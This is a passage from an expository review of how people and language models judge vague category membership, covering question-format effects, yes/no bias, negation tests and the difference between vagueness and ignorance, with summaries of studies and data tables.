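The two results are easier to reconcile if the amount of variation depends on the task. A model can settle on one answer with great confidence when the question is short and about a familiar object, but a whole article with no explicit distance gives it much more information to process and perhaps more sources of error.

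### Inside the models

A model's internal representations might show whether it has the graded sense of category membership that underlies people's split answers. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for this graded sense in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, using McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 data and two older sets of typicality ratings, 1,049 items in all. An item's typicality predicts well how many people will accept it as a member of the category, so a model with no trace of typicality would have trouble producing human-like rates of acceptance.

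The researchers first grouped the items by the similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, and compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, more than 40 models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer, which means they broadly separate categories such as furniture and fruit.

They then measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category's name, for instance "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. BERT, an older and much smaller model not built to generate text, reached 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories were generally worse at capturing typicality within them.

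This suggests that a model's word embeddings don't represent typicality in the way one might expect, but it is only indirect evidence about verdicts, because nobody asked these models whether a rug is furniture. The main figures come from the input layer, which represents each word before the model processes the sentence. Later layers could still combine information about rugs and furniture into a graded answer. The study also needed access to the embeddings, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

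### Different ways of reading off the split

How a single model appears to divide a range of cases can depend on whether we look at its embeddings, its probabilities or its written answers. *VAQUUM* shows this most directly. It collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people, who used a slider to rate how accurately statements such as "There are many horses in the image" described a photograph. Average ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose gradually with the number of objects, while those for "few" and "a few" fell.

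They then tested the models in three ways. First, they asked a model to describe the amount of something in the picture and measured how probable each statement was as its reply. For two models from the LLaVA family, these probabilities correlated moderately with people's ratings (up to 0.54). The correlation largely disappeared when the prompt was only to describe the image, with no mention of amounts.

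The second way was closest to the human task, since the models had to rate each statement's accuracy from 0 to 100. Several did so, but most of their ratings were near 0 or 100, even though the prompt listed 21 possible scores. The ratings for "many" still rose with the number of objects when averaged over many pictures, but a smooth average can hide how rarely a model gives a single picture an intermediate rating. The LLaVA models also accepted "some" almost regardless of the number of objects, perhaps because they took "There are some apples" to mean only that there are apples.

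In the third version, the models chose the most accurate statement from a list. Molmo, one of the models, had given probabilities for "a lot of" that correlated slightly negatively with people's ratings in the first test (−0.21), but in this version it agreed with them moderately (0.35). The photographs were the same, so whether Molmo's use of "a lot of" resembled people's depended on how the researchers asked.

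## Verdicts that flip with the form of the question

Rewording a question, or listing its answers in a different order, can reverse a language model's verdict. Critics can use this to argue that the reversals are artifacts and have nothing to do with vagueness:

1. Rewording a question without changing its meaning does not change whether the word applies to the item.
2. A judge whose verdict depends on whether the word applies will therefore give the same verdict under both wordings.
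3. Language models often give different verdicts under the two wordings.
4. So these flips do not come from the word.

People are a counterexample to the second premise. In the retest experiments, they changed 10 to 19 per cent of their answers even though the wording stayed the same. By the argument's standard, a student who changes her answer about bookends isn't responding to the meaning of "furniture" either. The premise is plausible for a chair, where the meaning of "furniture" requires one answer, but doubtful for bookends, because a competent speaker may lean one way today and the other way next month.

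A critic can repair the argument by confining it to clear cases, or by subtracting the reversals that occur when the same question is repeated. If a model reverses 5 per cent of its verdicts on exact repeats and 40 per cent after a rewording, the new wording must have caused most of the reversals. Some format effects in models remain after both repairs, because they extend to clear cases and are much larger than people's inconsistency when asked the same question again.

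### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Abhishek Purushothama, Junghyun Min, Brandon Waldon and Nathan Schneider measured how question format affects the verdicts of 15 models. They published the study as *Not ready for the bench*, a 2025 preprint, and *Prompting from the bench*, a longer version from 2026. Their 138 scenarios draw on real insurance policies, and each depends on the ordinary meaning of a word. In one, Steve's policy covers "car accessories", and a minor accident damages his satellite navigation system. The model must decide whether he is covered, given how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". In an earlier study, more than 1,300 Americans had judged the same scenarios, about 30 people for each.

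The researchers gave every model each scenario in nine question formats. They counted whichever verdict the model gave the higher probability, so any change in verdict came from the wording and not from random sampling. The table shows how often each format produced the opposite of the majority verdict across the nine formats for the same model and scenario. The questions in the table are shortened.

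| Question | Verdicts against the majority |
|---|---|
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
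| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |

Only 9 of the 2,070 pairs of a model and a scenario kept one verdict across all nine formats. Coin tosses would have produced about eight such pairs, since nine tosses all agree once in 256 attempts. But the models' answers were not random. A model that always answered "yes" and chose option A would split its verdicts five to four on every scenario, because "yes" means "covered" in four of the formats and "not covered" in three. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios.

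GPT-4 was steadier, giving the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats on 125 scenarios. The largest instruction-tuned Llama, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), varied much more, judging anywhere from 1 to 93 per cent of the scenarios to be covered, depending on the format. Uncertainty about words such as "accessory" seems unlikely to cause swings that large, since the scenarios stayed the same.

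The four formats that produce the most minority verdicts account for two thirds of them. Three of the four ask the model to disagree or contain a "not", so a model may fail them because it handles negation badly. The researchers note that the question combining "disagree" with "not" is hard for people too. But even across the other five formats, the verdict was the same in only 33 per cent of cases.

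This kind of bias can also make a model's verdicts look stable when it is tested with only one form of the question. With the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 scenarios.

### Whether the insurance verdicts followed people's

The main analysis in *Prompting from the bench* does not compare flips on scenarios where people agreed with flips on scenarios that divided them. The count of 9 in 2,070 can't show whether models flip more on the divisive scenarios, because nearly every scenario flipped. It does imply that all 15 models flipped on at least 129 of the scenarios. Unless nearly all the scenarios were borderline, many of those flips were on clear cases. A better check would count how many of the nine formats produced a verdict against the majority on each scenario, and compare that number with how evenly the 30 or so people had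 split.

The researchers compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who answered "covered". GPT-4 had the best result, an R² of 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question. This means that a straight line through its probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in that share. Llama 70B reached 0.52, and no other model got above 0.5. These figures are for each model's best question format, so they overstate the match a user could expect when picking a format in advance.

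With the most favourable cut-off, GPT-4's probabilities gave the same verdict as most people on 83 per cent of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched most people on 61 per cent. In one scenario where GPT-4 differed from the majority, a sculptor named Belinda fills a bathtub with paint. The tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers an escape of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 per cent of people agreed.

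The researchers deliberately tested 15 models that were not reasoning models, because they wanted to test a claim by the US judge Kevin Newsom. He had suggested that models can report how ordinary people use words because they train on so much ordinary text. The experiment is good evidence against that claim, but weak evidence about current reasoning models.

### Paraphrases and a follow-up question

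Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested far fewer cases, with many more variations of each. According to *Prompting from the bench*, Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios. The verdicts were very sensitive to wording across several models and training methods.

The paraphrases sometimes changed the scenario as well as the question, so some of them may have altered the case, and then the first premise of the argument would not apply. Choi also measured the relative probability of the two answers, which can vary a lot without the verdict flipping. If the probability of "covered" ranges from 55 to 95 per cent, "covered" is always the more likely answer.

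In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reversed a model's verdict by adding one question to the prompt. Their example came from a case in which Newsom had asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". A small Mistral model answered that it could be. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model answered that it typically wasn't.

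The addition doesn't change the literal question, but it suggests that "landscaping" may be the wrong word, and a person might take the hint too. The trampoline is also plausibly a borderline case. The model hedged both replies. In the first, it called the trampoline landscaping but preferred the narrower term "hardscaping", and in the second, it denied only that the trampoline was landscaping in the traditional sense. Waldon and colleagues generated one reply to each prompt and present the result as evidence that manipulation is possible, not as an estimate of how often it works.

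They also describe an experiment in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times in the same words. ChatGPT answered yes 68 times, said 18 times that this could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and attached conditions 14 times.

### A lean towards "yes" and a lower threshold

A model that tends to answer "yes" to any question can look as if it has a generous standard for what counts as furniture. If an item's margin over the model's threshold is *m*, lowering the threshold by *b* raises the margin to *m* + *b*. A bias of *b* towards the word "yes" also raises the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" to *m* + *b*. The chance of a yes is therefore the same in both cases for every item, and we can't tell them apart by asking plain questions, however many we ask.

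A negated question can distinguish a lower threshold from a bias towards "yes". Suppose the model must also answer "Is it false that a rug is furniture?" A consistent judge's score gap on this question is the negative of its gap on the plain one. If the threshold has fallen, the gap is therefore −(*m* + *b*). If the model has a bias towards "yes", the gap is −*m* + *b*, because the bias favours "yes" on both questions. The table gives the chances of a "yes" for a rug with a margin of 0 and a lamp with a margin of 3, with *b* equal to 1. The last row is for a model that overlooks the word "false".

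| Judge | Rug: "Is it furniture?" | Rug: "Is that false?" | Lamp: "Is it furniture?" | Lamp: "Is that false?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 50% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Lower threshold | 73% | 27% | 98% | 2% |
| Biased towards "yes" | 73% | 73% | 98% | 12% |
| Overlooks "false" | 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% |

The two percentages add up to 100 for a judge with a real standard, whether high or low. A yes-bias pushes the total above 100, mostly on borderline items.

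A single contradiction proves little, because even the unbiased judge, whose answers are independent draws, will say yes to both questions about the rug a quarter of the time and no to both another quarter. The biased judge will say yes to both 53 per cent of the time and no to both only 7 per cent, and this imbalance reveals the bias. The test also needs clear items, since the judge that overlooks "false" looks unbiased on the rug and contradicts itself badly only on the lamp.

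Two "no" answers can also be reasonable. A supervaluationist could deny both that "this rug is furniture" is true and that it is false. But this defence works only for borderline cases, so it doesn't cover a model that answers "no" to both questions about a chair, which is clearly furniture.

### Leaning towards "no"

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in five models, using questions about mostly legal texts in English, German and Polish. He compared a neutral question, such as whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void", with versions asking whether the model agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid. He concluded that in English the models leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

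The negation test gives a different result on Braun's own English counts. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 38 per cent of questions beginning "Do you agree" and 92 per cent of those beginning "Do you disagree". The two figures add up to 130 per cent, which suggests a lean towards "yes". The totals for three of the other models were between 120 and 128 per cent, and GPT-4o's was 98 per cent.

The two results may differ because Braun's conclusion depends on the neutral question, which always listed the option corresponding to "yes" first. If models tend to choose the first option, this order would have inflated that answer's share and made the yes-or-no versions seem biased towards "no" by comparison. Some models may also have treated "disagree" as "agree". That could explain why Llama 3.1 8B answered yes at similar rates to the two kinds of question (67 and 59 per cent), but not the results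 of the much larger model, whose two rates were far apart.

A more elaborate negation test can separate these causes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten recent models 20 moral dilemmas and asked whether they approved or opposed a course of action. He also varied the order of the answers and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. His measure of bias runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

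Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, of which the word "no" accounted for −0.70 and its position as the second option for −0.21. When letters replaced the words, the model showed almost no lean towards either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern, scoring only −0.08 with "yes" and "no" but leaning by 0.42 towards whichever letter stood for the affirmative verdict. A yes-or-no test can't separate a lean towards a word from a lean towards the verdict it expresses, and in Luna the two may have roughly cancelled out.

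These are moral questions, and "approve" and "oppose" are imperfect opposites, since a person can do neither. But the results matter for category verdicts because the contradictions occurred on dilemmas where a model's view was nearly balanced. Huang estimated that view separately, from ratings on numerical scales. When the ratings strongly favoured one side, the answers to the paired yes-or-no questions agreed. The contradictions always went in the same direction for a given model.

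The argument that these flips are an artifact is incomplete. A fixed push towards "no" flips low-margin items first, but it doesn't explain why the margin is small for a rug and large for a chair. The rug's margin could still be small because people disagree about rugs. So the question's wording can cause a flip that would not have happened if the category word had a clear boundary there.

The reply is less convincing when the push is very large. Even if every dilemma had been perfectly balanced, a score of −0.91 would require a shift in margin of about 3, which is enough to bring the lamp example in the table to even odds. A model with a push that strong will also reverse its verdict on many clear cases.

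### What a "yes" affirms

Some apparent flips come from misreading the model's answer. An English speaker who disagrees may answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing. In Japanese, "yes" to a neutral negative question normally confirms the negative.

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) studied how eight models use "yes" in six languages. The models read short stories about people's conduct and answered plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" Each reply had to begin with yes or no and continue as a sentence. The researchers classified each reply in two ways. They applied a fixed rule to the first word, counting "yes" as affirming the term named in the question, and they had another language model interpret the whole sentence.

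Negative questions mostly changed whether the models said "yes", not their underlying judgment. The two readings disagreed on 3.3 per cent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 per cent of replies to negative ones. When stronger models reviewed a sample of the disagreements after negative questions, they agreed with the sentence at least 93 per cent of the time. The sentences' judgments of the stories also closely matched those in replies written without any required opening, with a correlation of 0.94.

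The meaning of "yes" depended on small differences in wording. After "Don't you think?", English replies beginning with "yes" almost always affirmed the view named in the question. After "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?", they usually meant "I do not agree" or "I do not oppose".

One of the insurance formats has the same problem. The researchers scored "no" as "covered" when the question was "Is John not covered, yes or no?" They would have scored "yes" as "not covered", even if the model meant that John was covered. This can't explain most of the instability in that study, because the format was not among the four most damaging. Two of those four asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a quoted negative statement, which leaves less doubt about what "yes" means.

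On the plain questions, the answers still favoured "no" in every combination of model and language. On average, a model endorsed a judgment 22 percentage points less often by answering "yes" to it than by answering "no" to its opposite. For example, a model might condemn an act 39 per cent of the time when asked whether it was wrong and 61 per cent when asked whether it was right.

### Which formats also move people

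Agreement bias, answer order and negation affect people's answers too. Braun cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that agreement bias is about 10 per cent. If that means 10 percentage points, it would raise someone's chance of agreeing from 50 to 60 per cent, a shift in margin of about 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lean towards "no" was at least seven times as large.

Krosnick and Duane Alwin found in 1987 that people choose an answer more often when it appears near the top of a printed list. This resembles the effect on models of swapping options A and B. People can also fail a version of the negation test. They are more likely to say "no" when asked whether the government should allow something than to say "yes" when asked whether it should forbid it. Huang and colleagues cite survey research that separates a person's attitude from how she translates it into "yes" or "no",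 and they draw the same distinction for models in their own experiment.

So a format effect alone does not show that a judge misunderstands the word, since by that standard most survey respondents would misunderstand it too. People and models differ in the size of the effects and, on some measures, in their direction. According to Huang, a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models answered yes to both or no to both of two opposite moral questions far more often than human sensitivity to framing would suggest.

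No such comparison exists for the insurance scenarios, because the people who judged them saw only one format. Some of them would surely have been confused by "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" To find out how much of the instability is specific to models, researchers would need to give people all nine formats, spaced far enough apart that they couldn't remember their earlier answers.

### Models that reason before answering

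Reasoning seems to make verdicts flip much less often when a question is reworded, though not in every model or on every kind of question. *Prompting from the bench* describes a follow-up study by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026), who tested GPT-5 on similar insurance scenarios. With reasoning, its verdicts were fairly robust to rewording but still differed from people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026) also reports that leading models are less sensitive than small models to how these questions are framed, but sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to choose between yes and no.

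Part of the improvement probably comes from better handling of negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 groups of logically equivalent questions with different wording. On nested negations, it answered consistently in 50 per cent of groups without reasoning and 94 per cent with it. But its consistency over all the groups stayed at 86.6 per cent, because reasoning made it less consistent on questions about quantifiers such as "all" and "some". These questions have correct answers, so the inconsistency came from errors in logic rather than from vague words.

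In Huang's experiment, reasoning brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, and Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of any kind at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped preferring the second option but still leaned towards the word "no". The name of a setting can also be misleading, since Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99 per cent of requests at low effort.

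Recent models also differ in how much rewording affects them. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal questions as an ordinary person might put them, either calmly or in distress. The effect on the three frontier models it tested ranged from almost none to significant.

Robustness to rewording does not make a model's verdicts human-like, since a verdict that never changes can't reflect an even division among people. Reasoning also does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer twice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked commercial reasoning models which side should win a legal case, and found that the same model could give different answers to an identical prompt. *Prompting from the bench* also describes their work.

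## Telling vagueness from ignorance

A model that splits evenly between yes and no, however the question is worded, may simply not know a fact. Suppose it does this on both "Is a tomato a vegetable?" and "Does the Uruguayan flag have red in it?" Two runs will differ 50 per cent of the time on either question, so the flip rate doesn't show whether the model's doubt comes from vagueness or ignorance. Anyone can settle the second question by looking up the flag, but someone who knows all about tomatoes may still hesitate over the first, because cooks treat them as vegetables and botanists class them as fruit.

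### Two kinds of partial belief

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer argues that doubt about a borderline case and doubt about an unknown fact are different states of mind. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, explains and criticises the proposal. Someone who thinks she probably left her glasses at the office has what Schiffer calls a standard partial belief. It measures her uncertainty about a fact, and she would usually admit that she could be better placed to judge. Someone watching soldiers march past in order of decreasing height has a vagueness-related partial belief when she grows less confident that the man in front of her is tall. She can see him perfectly well and doesn't think she is missing some further fact about whether he is tall.

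Degrees of belief that come from vagueness also combine differently from those that come from ignorance. Schiffer imagines Tom Cruise losing his hair strand by strand while putting on weight, until he is borderline bald and borderline fat. An onlooker might think there is a 0.6 chance that he weighs over 220 pounds and a 0.6 chance that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If these are independent, the chance that both are true is only 0.36, so she should doubt the combined claim even though she leans towards each half. But if she is mildly inclined to call him fat and equally inclined to call him bald, it seems reasonable for her to be just as inclined to call him both. Schiffer's rule gives a vague "and" statement the lower of the degrees of belief in its two halves, so if each is 0.6, the whole is also 0.6.

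The rule has odd consequences. In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane supposes that Tek is taller than Tim and that both are borderline tall. Someone believes to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. She then also believes to degree 0.5 that Tek is not tall, so the rule assigns 0.4 to both "Tim is tall and Tek is not" and "Tim and Tek are both tall", even though the first statement calls the shorter man tall and denies that the taller one is. MacFarlane still finds the basic distinction compelling but thinks it needs better rules.

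Epistemicists see no deep difference between vagueness and ignorance, since they count doubt about whether a borderline man is bald as ignorance too. So they must say that someone who half-believes that Harry is bald, that he is thin and that he is nice should be much less confident that he is all three. MacFarlane thinks this is counterintuitive.

Even if Schiffer is right about how people combine their doubts, the combination test doesn't single out vagueness. Wright invents the word "schmall", which applies to anyone under five foot six and to nobody over six feet, with no rule for anyone in between. Doubts about whether a man of five foot ten is schmall would not multiply down either, although the word is incompletely defined rather than vague. The test distinguishes not knowing a fact from having no rule to apply, but a rule can be missing for reasons other than vagueness.

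Philosophers also disagree about whether to keep the two kinds of belief apart when making decisions. Nicholas Smith proposes merging them into one overall degree of belief. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* replies that two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can still choose differently. If so, the overall degree of belief leaves out something that matters to the decision.

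### Known unknowns

If people can tell which questions they are unsure about, an "unsure" option should make their answers more consistent when they are asked twice, because they can choose it both times instead of guessing. Hampton, Aina and colleagues tested this in four experiments with London students (*The Rumsfeld Effect*, 2012).

The threshold account of categorisation predicts no improvement from adding an "unsure" option. A person then needs two thresholds, one between "definitely yes" and "unsure" and another between "unsure" and "definitely no". Each can shift from week to week as much as a single threshold would.

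In the first experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. A third of the statements were about categories ("An olive is a fruit"), a third were general knowledge, and a third were about the student's own past ("I have met a celebrity"). Half the students could answer only true or false. The others chose between "100% sure it's true", "100% sure it's false" and "Not 100% sure either way". The second experiment tested 62 students on 132 category statements, two weeks apart. The third experiment tested 44 students on new general knowledge statements and on personal beliefs and aspirations.

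There are more ways to change an answer with three options than with two, so to compare the groups fairly, the researchers merged the three answers into two. They did this first by setting "definitely true" against the other two answers and then by doing the same with "definitely false", and they averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed. The figures for the third experiment are approximate because they come from rounded counts.

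| Statements | Changed, two options | Changed, three options | "Unsure" answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories (first experiment) | 18 | 19 | 54 |
| Categories (second experiment) | 17 | 16 | 54 |
| General knowledge (first) | 18 | 10 | 81 |
| General knowledge (third) | 19 | 8 | 91 |
| Own past (first) | 12 | 14 | 53 |
| Beliefs (third) | 9 | 12 | 77 |
| Aspirations (third) | 9 | 12 | 58 |

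The extra option roughly halved the changes in general knowledge answers and made no reliable difference to anything else. The lack of an effect on category answers is fairly secure, since the second experiment had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. Students who were unsure about a fact mostly stayed unsure, but those who were unsure whether something was a fruit or a sport had only about an even chance of saying so again. Some answers even switched between certainly true and certainly false, including 4 to 7 per cent of category answers and 1 to 3 per cent of general knowledge answers.

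Part of the improvement on facts could come from how few definite answers students gave. They used "unsure" for more than half of the general knowledge statements, and someone who hardly ever answers "definitely true" will nearly always avoid that answer both times. The researchers therefore adjusted for how lopsided the answers to each item were, and in the third experiment the difference between facts and the other statements remained.

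The fourth experiment gave 40 students a single scale with four answers: "100% sure it's true", "probably true", "probably false" and "100% sure it's false". For general knowledge, students were more consistent between sessions about whether they were 100% sure a statement was true, or 100% sure it was false, than about which side of the true/false line they chose. The correlations between sessions were 0.83 and 0.88 for the two "100% sure" lines and 0.77 for the line between true and false. For categories, and for likes and dislikes, consistency did not differ reliably between the lines.

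Hampton and colleagues explain the results by what people find when they search their memory. Someone who knows nothing about the Uruguayan flag finds nothing and says she is unsure, and the same happens the following week. Someone asked about an olive finds plenty of relevant information, weighs it and compares the result with a threshold. Asking her for certainty only raises the threshold. The researchers predict that people would give a stable "unsure" to a category question about something wholly unfamiliar, such as whether euglena (a single-celled organism) is an animal.

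On this explanation, an unstable "unsure" is not specific to vagueness. Whether someone has ever bought a lottery ticket is a matter of fact, yet the students' answers about their own past followed the same pattern as their answers about categories. A student with a little evidence about a flag should waver too, since she has something to weigh. The experiment separates having nothing to go on from having conflicting or inconclusive considerations, and ignorance can take either form. The researchers also had no systematic way to choose representative facts or memories, so the size of the contrast may depend on which ones they chose.

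### Tall and not tall

Someone who doesn't know whether a flag has red in it has no reason to say that it both does and doesn't. But many people will say something of this form about a borderline case. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 Canadian university students a picture of five men in a police line-up, ranging in height from 5 ft 4 in to 6 ft 6 in. For each man, the students marked four statements as true, false or "can't tell". The table gives the percentages for the man in the middle, who was 5 ft 11 in.

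| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46 | 45 | 9 |
| He is not tall | 25 | 67 | 8 |
| He is tall and not tall | 45 | 41 | 14 |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 54 | 42 | 4 |

More students accepted the apparent contradiction "tall and not tall" than rejected it. Of the 41 who accepted "neither", 22 also accepted "tall and not tall". Of the 34 who accepted "tall and not tall", 11 had marked both "tall" and "not tall" as false.

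The epistemic explanation comes from an earlier study in which Bonini and colleagues asked Italian students about the word "tall". In one trial, students put the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall at 178 cm on average, and the greatest height that makes it false at 167 cm. Bonini and colleagues suggested that people assume a sharp boundary, don't know where it is, and would rather withhold a word than misapply it. Alxatib and Pelletier reply that cautious people who felt ignorant should have chosen "can't tell" more often, and should have rejected "tall and not tall".

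Supervaluationism counts a statement as true only if it is true on every way of making "tall" precise. This makes neither "tall" nor "not tall" true of a borderline man, which fits the students who rejected both. But it also makes "tall and not tall" false of everyone. Subvaluationism requires truth on only one way of making the word precise, so it makes "tall" and "not tall" both true of the man in the middle. Only 4 per cent of students accepted both.

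Fuzzy logic gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If "he is tall" is true to degree 0.6, "he is not tall" is true to degree 0.4, and the contradiction "he is tall and not tall" gets the lower value, 0.4. This resembles the overall percentages, which rise for the contradiction as the men approach middling height. Fuzzy logic does not explain the 11 students, however, because it never makes the contradiction truer than either of its parts.

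Alxatib and Pelletier propose that "tall" has a strong reading (tall on every sharpening) and a weak one (tall on at least one). People normally choose the strong reading because it is more informative, so they deny both that a borderline man is tall and that he is not tall. The strong reading would make "tall and not tall" trivially false, so they switch to the weak one, on which the phrase describes a borderline case. An epistemicist could use part of this account and say that "tall and not tall" is just a way of saying "of middling height", in which case accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a view about boundaries.

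The line-up results also help interpret the negation test for models. People rejected both simple statements about five times as often as they accepted both (21 against 4 per cent). So a model that often says no to both a borderline statement and its negation answers as some people do, but one that often says yes to both answers as very few people do.

### Separating a model's doubts

Researchers who study language models draw a line much like Schiffer's. Epistemic uncertainty, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines it, comes from what the model doesn't know. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the task, for instance because the question is ambiguous or has several correct answers. (The word "epistemic" here has nothing to do with epistemicism.)

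Probabilities for a single prompt don't show which kind of uncertainty is present, so researchers vary the question or the model. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes both approaches. One generates several clarified or altered versions of a question and measures how much the answers vary. The other pools the predictions of several models to isolate the uncertainty that comes from the question.

A common calculation for clarified versions of a question uses entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between yes and no, and 0 for certainty. The average entropy within each version counts as missing knowledge, and the rest of the total entropy counts as uncertainty in the question. The table applies this calculation to three invented cases, each with two clarifications and an even split overall.

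| Question | Clarifications | Chance of yes | Missing knowledge | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tomato a vegetable? | In cooking; in botany | 98%; 2% | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Does Uruguay's flag have red in it? | The current flag; the flag in 2000 | 50%; 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Is a rug furniture? | For a stock database; for a tax rule | 50%; 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The method handles the tomato and the flag correctly but attributes the doubt about the rug to missing knowledge. People would show similar doubt after clarification, since the students in Chicago reversed their category judgments about as often with a stated purpose as without one. If the clarifications instead specified a boundary, such as "count anything that can be moved", the doubt about the rug would move to the last column. So for a vague word, the result depends on which clarifications the researcher generates.

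Pooling models can make shared ignorance look like vagueness. This happens if several models are all split on the flag because their training text rarely mentions it.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers are often redundant or misleading as a sign of ambiguity, because they also reflect what the model knows. It therefore measures the variety of interpretations directly. This suits a question such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", which could refer to different championships. It suits a vague word such as "furniture" less well, because the word's boundary could lie in many places but it has no list of distinct interpretations.

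*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate fully, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division between them too crude for language models.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, ran the most controlled comparison. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single correct answer, another had several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third lacked a detail that anyone would need to answer it. They then tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models by checking how well each measure picked out the answers to discard. A measure scores 1 if it discards the worst answers first and 0 if it does no better than chance.

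In Goloburda and colleagues' study, the best measure scored 0.64 on questions with one correct answer. Its score fell to 0.43 when they mixed in the questions with missing details, and no other measure exceeded 0.45. Asking models to state their own confidence worked well on the single-answer questions (0.61) but poorly on those with several correct answers (0.26). So we can't tell from a low confidence score whether a model lacks a fact, has several good answers to choose from, or needs a clearer question. None of the three question types depended on a vague word, so the study doesn't show how these measures would handle a borderline case such as a rug.

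### Offering a model a third answer

A researcher can let a model answer "neither" instead of inferring the source of its doubt from its probabilities. Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neither True nor False*, using sentences about groups. If three of five hearts on a card are red, neither "The hearts were red" nor "The hearts weren't red" seems true. The prompt states how many hearts are red, so missing information can't explain the doubt. But the difficulty comes from how English treats plurals, not from a vague word.

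The researchers gave seven small open-weight models 100 such scenarios and the options "True", "False" and "Neither". On average, the models chose "Neither" for both the sentence and its negation in only 5 per cent of scenarios, and no model did so in more than 15 per cent. They chose "Neither" for 40 per cent of the positive sentences but only 8 per cent of the negative ones, and called most of the negative ones false. For four of the seven models, the most common response was to call both sentences false. The models made almost no mistakes on the controls, such as "All the hearts were red", so they had understood the facts.

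Explaining the rule in the prompt had opposite effects on different models. Yi-1.5 went from choosing "Neither" for both sentences in 1 per cent of scenarios to doing so in 56 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B went from 2 per cent to none, and called both sentences false in 99 per cent. A model's use of a third option evidently depends on the instructions as well as the case. These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. A much larger model, Llama 3 70B, also hardly ever chose "unsure" when asked whether a fake watch is still a watch.

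A third option might also fail to separate vagueness from ignorance, because a model could choose "neither" both for a rug and for a flag it knows nothing about. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) proposes asking for separate scores for truth, falsity and indeterminacy. It predicts very high indeterminacy and low truth for "The number of stars in the universe is even", but high truth and moderate indeterminacy for the claim that a man of 1.75 metres is tall. However, a model might produce that pattern because its training text discusses vagueness, so researchers would need to check the scores against its verdicts.

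The Rumsfeld experiments suggest a way to check this. A researcher would ask a model the same factual and category questions many times, with and without an "unsure" option. If models resemble people, the option should make answers about obscure facts much steadier but leave answers about borderline items roughly as unstable as before. A limited search found no study that has tried this on a language model, and none that offered models "unsure" or "borderline" as an answer to ordinary category questions, such as whether a rug is furniture.

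The experiment would need a different analysis from the human one. In this invented example, a model given only two options splits evenly on both questions. The last column merges the three answers into two, as Hampton and colleagues did.

| Question | Yes, unsure, no | Two runs differ, two options | Two runs differ, three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Uruguay's flag have red in it? | 2%, 96%, 2% | 50% | 4% |
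| Are bookends furniture? | 30%, 40%, 30% | 50% | 42% |

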